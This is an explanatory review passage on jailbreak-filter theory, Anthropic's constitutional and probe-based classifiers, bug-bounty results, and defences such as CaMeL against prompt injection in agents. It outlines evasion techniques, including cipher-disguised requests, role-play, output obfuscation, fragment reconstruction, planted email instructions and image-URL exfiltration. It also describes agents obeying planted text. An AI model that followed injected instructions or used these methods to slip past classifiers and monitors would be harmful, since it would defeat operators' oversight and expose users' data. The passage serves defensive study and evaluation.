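Ball and colleagues also prove two variants that cover more powerful filters, including ones slower than the protected model. Both use ordinary encryption instead of a time-lock puzzle.

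In the first variant, G′ and M′ share a secret key that the filter doesn't have. In the second, M′ publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a request and keeps the matching decryption key secret, so the filter can't read the request even with the published key. Both variants need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem, but they require a model that holds a key for the attackers' benefit.

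A separate theorem concerns output filters, which read both the prompt and the answer. Here the model hides harmful content in an ordinary-looking answer, behind a puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve. The harm appears only after someone has taken the time to solve the puzzle. The filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model.

This result applies only where harm is hard to recognise. If the shop's chatbot prints the staff discount code in its answer, a filter that has a list of valid codes can catch it with a simple search. Ball and colleagues' more realistic example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

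### Judging meaning and matching strings

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that judges meaning faces a different problem from one that matches strings. For example, if a model must not reveal the discount code "KETTLE20", a program can perfectly enforce a ban on that string by checking the characters. But the model could still reveal the code by spelling it backwards, which would not break the ban on the string.

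Their argument about inputs uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, or instructions that amount to one, so no filter can always determine what would happen if the model followed them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and prompt lengths, but they point to antivirus software as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

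The second argument covers texts of limited length, but only for outputs. Suppose the shop permits the answer "We open at nine" and forbids the answer that gives the code. A customer could agree with the model on a substitution that turns the forbidden answer into the permitted one. If the filter must block any text from which the customer can recover forbidden content, it must also block "We open at nine". The same reasoning applies to every permitted answer, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

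However, a customer who could set up that substitution would already know the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general method, such as a cipher. The construction by Ball and colleagues produces no odd-looking text, so an operator couldn't stop it by blocking text that looks enciphered. It also doesn't need the model and the recipient to share a secret.

A user can also request harmless-looking parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts, and they can get past string matching too. In an extreme case, a chatbot allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" could reveal an eight-character code, one bit at a time, in 64 conversations. This assumes that the input filter allows the questions and that the model makes no mistakes. In more ordinary cases, the user has to know how the parts fit together.

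### Vassilev's use of Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the much broader claim that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. The proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, then publicised it in June 2026.

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided an algorithm can list the axioms. Vassilev uses a later form of the result, by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof has four steps:

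1. Take the set of all prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which it found one.
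4. That program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, yet it outputs x. This contradicts the statement it has just verified.

So the checker can never verify the statement for large n, although it is true for infinitely many prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

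This conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, which has nothing to do with whether x is harmful. The policy also blocks the prompts in the argument by definition, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that outputs it.

For example, suppose the shop's chatbot accepts only three fixed questions, all about opening hours, and blocks every other text. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but no prompt will get it to reveal the discount code. Glukhov and colleagues discuss restrictions of this kind and raise practical objections. A restricted model is much less useful, and checking every combination of permitted inputs and outputs could take an unreasonable amount of computation. Every useful filter may well have gaps, but showing that would require a different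 proof.

Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further problem if short programs can output every blocked prompt, because the statement is then false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't verify the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement.

Vassilev also argues informally that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules, and gives fictional and professional framing as examples. This argument fits the test results better, but the proof doesn't use ambiguity. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof holds.

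### Existence and cost

A proof that an attack exists doesn't show how long it will take to find. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding one, and NIST describes the practical goal as making new exploits require more resources than attackers have. Only tests can measure what an attack requires, as Nasr and colleagues did by counting the queries their attacks needed.

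In the theorem by Ball and colleagues, attacks take little compute only against M′, which has a built-in routine for finding and obeying hidden requests. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that the theorem doesn't show that any deployed model is open to a jailbreak. An attacker would first need someone to replace the ordinary model with M′.

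Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it can't inspect, so its filter would have to work for every possible model. The argument is good when a regulator distrusts a developer, but it matters less to a company that trained its own model and is worried about its customers.

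The revised paper also includes an experiment that doesn't use a specially built model. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 88% when a simple cipher disguised them. A small version of ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%. Quanta reports that a related attack also worked on several commercial chatbots. These results show that attackers can exploit differences in ability between a filter and a model, but they don't test the theorem's limit. Simple ciphers take very little computation to decode, so a developer could train a filter to recognise them or have it decode the text first.

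The theorem also may not cover the filters that companies use. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, but the theorem requires a bigger gap than that may suggest. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that does a hundredth of the model's work. The revised paper's conclusion that spending on safety must at least match spending on capability therefore goes well beyond the proof, which compares running times.

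### Fiction and access to the model's internals

The theorem doesn't explain why filters miss the request for a short story containing the staff discount code. The request isn't encrypted, and a filter may interpret every word correctly and still be unable to determine whether the story will contain the real code. A filter with ten times the model's computing power would have the same difficulty, but a list of valid codes would help even a very small filter if it could check the model's answer. The riddle about those who wear the apron is closer to the theorem, because a more capable filter could solve it.

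The main theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. M′ must decrypt a hidden request before answering it, so a monitor that could read the model's intermediate results might find the request there in plain form. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out defences such as probes. Glukhov and colleagues also exclude such methods from their analysis, though they doubt that anyone could guarantee that the methods are reliable. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs both access to the internals and about as much computing power as the model, but they don't prove that the two together would be enough. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might still fool an equally powerful filter with inputs designed for it.

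## Classifiers that read the whole conversation and the answer

Anthropic's two published generations of classifiers use more than the prompt, unlike the filters in the main theorem. The 2025 system also reads the model's answer as the model writes it. The 2026 system reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and also uses the model's internal activations.

### What a single message leaves out

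Crescendo, the multi-turn attack from 2024, works partly because each message can build on the model's last answer. A customer might ask the shop's chatbot why retailers give staff discounts, then what the codes usually look like, then for a made-up example. The next message could ask for "something closer to the real one". That message mentions neither staff nor a code, so a filter that scores it alone has almost no evidence of an attack.

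An escalating conversation ends with an answer that contains the forbidden content. A request split into harmless parts, like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe, may never produce such an answer. A classifier that reads the whole conversation could catch either attack, but it can't connect parts requested in separate conversations.

Reading the whole conversation and the answer takes a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the input averaged 19,323 tokens and the answer 607. An encoder limited to 512 tokens would have to cut an input of that length into 38 segments, and the parts of a split request could end up in different segments.

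### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues designed Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. The "constitution" is a set of written rules describing harmful and harmless content. A shop's rules might list revealing a staff discount code or helping a customer guess one as harmful, and explaining public vouchers or where to enter a code at checkout as harmless.

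The team then uses language models to turn the rules into training data:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions that cover both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. The team translates and paraphrases the texts and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping the meaning.
4. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including attacks that take several turns.

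The training data also include harmless texts from contractors. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor synthetic attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

The harmless list teaches the classifier where the boundary lies. Sharma and colleagues found that specifying permitted content was essential for limiting false alarms. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. This is slower than editing the policy of a guard model that reads its policy with every request, but much faster than collecting examples by hand.

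### The input and output classifiers

The 2025 system uses two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's text and predicts a verdict as its next token, much like the guard models described earlier. Its training also covers attempts to agree on a code with the protected model, since a coded answer could get past a classifier that reads only the answer.

The output classifier produces a score z_t after each token t, and the system stops the answer as soon as the resulting probability p_t exceeds a threshold. Chatbots display an answer as they generate it, so a classifier that waited for the end would either delay the whole answer or act too late.

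Training is harder because each answer has only one label, y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier has to predict that label from the beginning of the answer. Sharma and colleagues minimise

L = λ L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where the sum runs over every token. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same loss that developers use for encoders. The next-token term is the ordinary loss for predicting text. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as, and λ sets its weight.

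The probability combines the current score with the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_s), over all s ≤ t

ω is 0 at the start of training, so every token's own score contributes to learning. ω then rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When ω is 1, an answer whose tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.7 from the second token onwards. This matches how the system works in use, because a stopped answer stays stopped even if the next sentence would have been harmless.

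A streaming classifier can still stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system eventually blocked 96.70%. Sharma and colleagues cut the answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them and had a language model check the text before the cutoff. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have received harmful information.

### Results of the 2025 system

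The main result comes from 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts based on ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The share of Claude.ai traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

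The test included attack techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, but it was still a static test. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds by maximising detection on their jailbreak dataset, which probably inflates the result a little.

A separate experiment measured how much each part contributed. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time and the ordinary safety-trained model 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but it belonged to a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for any company to deploy it as a chatbot.

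The human attackers had tested the same prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

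Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would also have exposed worrying gaps. The reports give his objection some support, because nine of them contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. They illustrate this with a 50-step process, assuming that an unrestricted model gets a novice through each step 95% of the time, which gives about an 8% chance of completing the whole process. Their best attacker's results suggest a success rate of about 77% per step with the classifiers in place, or about two in a million overall. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again, so the figures are only illustrative.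 The argument also doesn't apply to secrets that a single answer can reveal, such as the staff discount code in the shop's chatbot.

In many of the better reports, participants exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. They reworded a question until it seemed innocent, or got such a long answer that it matched many items on the grader's checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

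### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

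Role-play was among the most successful strategies, along with ciphers, prompt injection, and replacing sensitive words with harmless ones. Framing could therefore still get past the classifiers, although Anthropic doesn't say how many successful attacks depended on it.

Anthropic points out that the participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. But a motivated attacker may have much longer than a week.

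### Two weaknesses of separate classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that the 2025 design handled badly. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of the request through harmless material, and the protected model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in coded or metaphorical language.

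Obfuscation exploits the fact that one classifier reads only the input and the other only the output. Suppose a customer persuades the chatbot to call the staff discount code the name of the shop's cat. The input classifier might pass the message as a harmless game, and the output classifier would then see only a sentence about a cat. You have to read both the message and the answer to know that the name is the discount code.

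These attacks also made the protected model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and to 49% with the second. Random guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

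An attacker who has to use such a method may get unreliable instructions, which offers some protection. But the difference between 32.3% and 49% shows that the model's loss of ability depends on the method. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of it.

### The exchange classifier

They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, like an input filter. If the prompt passes, it keeps scoring the exchange as the answer arrives, a batch of tokens at a time. The system stores the computation for the prompt and reuses it, so the classifier doesn't reread 19,000 tokens for every batch.

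In the cat example, the classifier now reads the agreement about the name and the name itself as one text. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the fragments in its answer, and the result resembles the ciphers that the classifier learned to block.

The team kept the same training method and gave the existing input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, the answers to read as well. This took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, mainly because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

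### Why the answer helps against fiction

An exchange classifier with a list of valid discount codes can let the customer's short story begin and stop it if a real code appears. This can work despite the fictional framing because a story is only useful to the attacker if it contains information they can use outside it. In a technical subject, that information is usually quantities, materials and steps in a workable order.

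A new frame may also change the prompt more than the answer. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that output classifiers did better on jailbreak techniques left out of training than on familiar ones. They suggest that the techniques were new only to the input classifier, since the answers still resembled the harmful answers in the training data. They also suggest that the unfamiliar jailbreaks may have degraded the model's answers in ways that made them look more suspicious. Neither explanation is specific to fiction, and neither paper reports a separate miss rate for stories.

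Reading the answer also lets an operator be more lenient with novelists. If the classifier can stop a dangerous answer partway through, the operator can set a higher threshold for blocking the prompt and allow more requests for fiction. A novelist then loses part of an answer only if the story becomes too technical.

But reading the answer doesn't always reveal whether it is harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that even their grader, which read complete answers, sometimes confused general knowledge with instructions someone could act on. Repaired code, as in the dispute over Fable 5, can be just as ambiguous. The proof about output filters covers answers whose harm is too well hidden for any efficient classifier to find.

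### A cheap classifier before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms use some extra computation but don't block users. The team could therefore give it a low threshold.

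The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and sends it about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of it. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test data. They did this to avoid the problem that undermines cascades of word-count classifiers, which confidently label some attacks harmless. An attack unlike any in the test data could still get through. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for GPT-5, but its first stage checks only whether a text concerns biology. A disguise that hides harmful intent wouldn't fool that check unless it also hid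 the subject.

### The probe and its training

The small classifier was now the main expense, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe on the protected model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. For each token t, the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψ_t, and calculates

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where W and b are learned. This is the same formula as for a linear classifier on word counts, applied to much richer features. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

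Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first averages the scores over a window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) × (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))

The team used M = 16. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4, the average is −3.25, so a single odd word doesn't stop the answer. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

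The other change concerns which tokens count most in training. As with the output classifier, every exchange has a single label, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving those paragraphs low scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead use

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ)

where both sums run over all tokens from position M onwards. The weights add up to 1, and the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour those tokens, and the team set it to 1.

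For example, a probe might give three points in a story averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, with the assistant reading out the real code at the third. The label is 1. With equal weights the loss would be 2.7, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. With the new weights the third point counts for 99.8%, and the loss is about 0.06. If the code is invented, the label is 0 and the high score at the third point is a false alarm. The loss is then 3.0 with the new weights and 1.0 with equal weights. Under the new weights, low scores on a harmless opening therefore add little to the loss, while any confident false alarm adds a lot. This suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer.

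The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the small classifier from the cascade and slightly more than with the large one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone.

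In the final system, the probe reads everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its answer. That is plausible, but the human attackers in the final test faced the probe and the classifier together, so their results don't show how the probe would do alone. Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler internal signal, which missed many persuasive prompts.

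### Did each version improve on the last?

Cunningham and colleagues had human attackers test four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection, because an attack can count without being universal.

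The number of attempts differed, so the paper compares findings per query. The intervals below are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Protected model | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
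| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

A Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur. If the expected number of findings is μ, the probability of exactly k findings is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

For the final system, which had one finding, the upper end of the interval is the μ at which one finding or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

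e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million. That is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system.

All four intervals overlap, which doesn't prove that the systems are equally robust, but comparing the oldest and newest directly is also inconclusive. If those two had the same rate, there would be about a 15% chance that the newest accounted for at most one of their 14 combined findings. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight findings in 993,000 queries, and if they had the same rate as the oldest, a result at least that favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. The counts therefore give moderate support to the idea that reading exchanges helps, but they don't show how the exchange classifier, the cascade and the final system rank against each other.

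The true uncertainty is probably larger, because queries are not independent. One skilled participant can account for several findings, and someone refining an attack may send thousands of similar prompts.

The tests also protected different models, which vary in their safety training and their ability to follow a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, citing the earlier finding that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and the final system, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. Those changes should have made attacks easier or more attractive. But the team also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

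The time attackers needed gives some further evidence. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none did against the cascade or the final system during the bounty programme. The final system's only high-risk finding took 30 hours.

Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. In February 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

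All the questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users need detailed answers about making these, so a classifier can block such answers with relatively few false alarms. The results are little evidence of how well a classifier would work on subjects such as fraud or computer security, where harmless and harmful requests overlap much more. The tests also focused on users seeking information, so they don't show whether an exchange classifier would detect an agent following an instruction planted in an email.

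### Fewer refusals at a lower cost

The evidence on cost is much stronger than the evidence on robustness.

| System | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% reduction, but that compares it with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. The reduction was only about a third when compared with the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade, and its clear advantage over those two is its lower cost.

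The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the classifiers ran alongside the model without affecting users. It covers everything the system flagged, so the share of wrongly flagged requests can't be much higher. At that rate, a million requests would lead to about 500 refusals, which equals the number of false alarms at the higher threshold in the earlier invented example. The rate may be much higher than average for chemists and biologists, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

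### Classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic now uses classifiers of this kind for cybersecurity as well as weapons. According to The Hacker News (2026), the cybersecurity classifier for Claude Fable 5 covers offensive work in general, including scouting a target and moving through its network. Another is meant to catch distillation, in which someone tries to extract a model's abilities to train a competitor.

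According to the system card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skills because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers flag. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise ordinary cyber tasks, but weaker evidence that they recognise disguised ones. The Hacker News notes that one internal evaluation of the safeguards included no attempts to evade them.

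Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is no more capable overall than Fable 5. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5's cyber safeguards follow the two-stage design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model judges the flagged conversations. It also reports that Opus 5 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but that the safeguards still block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. A user who wants flaws found in source code therefore has no reason to disguise the request as a repair job, and the classifier no longer has to separate genuine repair requests from disguised ones.

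In September, Anthropic again released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Releasing two versions lets an operator keep a strict classifier for the public without denying those abilities to users it has vetted.

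One of Anthropic's risk reports lists real-time classifiers as a protection alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme and rapid response to new attacks. Offline monitoring could cover a gap that exchange classifiers leave, because someone who reviews an account's history can connect the parts of a request that the user spread over several conversations.

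## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

Every classifier described so far lets some attacks through, so operators also try to limit what a successful attack can achieve. How far they can do that depends on how the attack causes harm. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a content failure, in which a chatbot writes something harmful, from an authorisation failure, in which an agent does something harmful.

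If a planted email tricks the shop's agent into leaking delivery times, the agent still has to write to the tracking file, and a program can block that step whatever prompted it. If a customer gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the answer itself is the harm, so a person or a model has to judge its content. The staff discount code falls in between, because it is text, but a simple program can recognise it.

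### Separating instructions from data

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Permission limits restrict what the model can do even if an attack deceives it.

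The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans the work and another reads the untrusted text. Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to find the supplier's latest email and enter the new delivery time in the calendar.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the time and updates the calendar.
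2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the email as a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the delivery time.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains in its summary of the system.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the tags on its arguments, then allows or denies it.

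If the email also contains the line "Log this change in the tracking file", nothing happens, because the program has no step that writes to that file. A stranger could still supply a false delivery time, which would end up in the calendar. The policy check is for more serious tampering with data. If the manager had asked the agent to send the stock list to the address in the email, a stranger could change that address without changing the program. A policy could then deny the call because the stranger isn't one of the list's permitted readers.

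In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the multi-agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
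| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL did so when one agent passed work to another. The main agent copied text from a web page or file into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model then treated an instruction planted in that text as a request from its user. The multi-agent version of CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read.

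The two strongest models resisted nearly all these attacks without CaMeL, so the test is a poor measure of how much CaMeL helps them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that no attack may have succeeded against GPT-5.5 because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that stronger ones might still work.

### What permission limits cost

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The multi-agent version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the planner must write the whole program before it has seen any data.

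Those tests used no data policies, which can reduce task completion much further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on 16 banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% and 71% of the harmless runs, compared with 37.5% for both models with policies. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them. On these tasks, separating instructions from data provided nearly all the measured protection, and the policies cut task completion by almost half.

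The original results were more favourable. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Sixteen banking tasks are a small sample, and several require the agent to act on a file's contents, which strict policies forbid.

Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can approve the use of particular untrusted data before the agent has read any of it. The agent completed between 65% and 75% of the harmless runs, depending on the model, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The manager who tells the shop's agent to do what a supplier's email asks takes the same risk. Tracking where the text came from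 can't prevent such attacks, because the user authorised the agent to obey that source.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL itself. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL may try again, but it doesn't track what the retry reveals. If the block depended on a secret, such as whether an account balance exceeds some amount, an attacker able to trigger repeated attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time.

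Researchers have tested permission limits mostly against fixed attacks. Many detectors also looked strong in such tests before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of what the task requires. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6%. They used one handwritten attack template and a weak model with seven billion parameters, and they describe the result as consistent with such limits being harder to beat, not as proof. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), adaptive attacks had a 0% success rate against a constrained agent, but the test assumed an ideal policy for every task.

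*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that run shell commands. Neither Progent nor a simplified imitation of CaMeL clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The study limits these conclusions to its own adaptations of the two defences. Still, a shell command can do almost anything, so rules for a shell are probably much harder to write than rules for a calendar.

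### Where data may go, and what the user approves

An operator can also leave the agent's plan alone and check only the dangerous steps. OpenAI, which expects some social engineering of agents to succeed, uses a check in ChatGPT called Safe Url, meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The EchoLeak attack sent stolen details out in the web address of an image, so a check of this kind would examine that address without needing to recognise the email as an attack.

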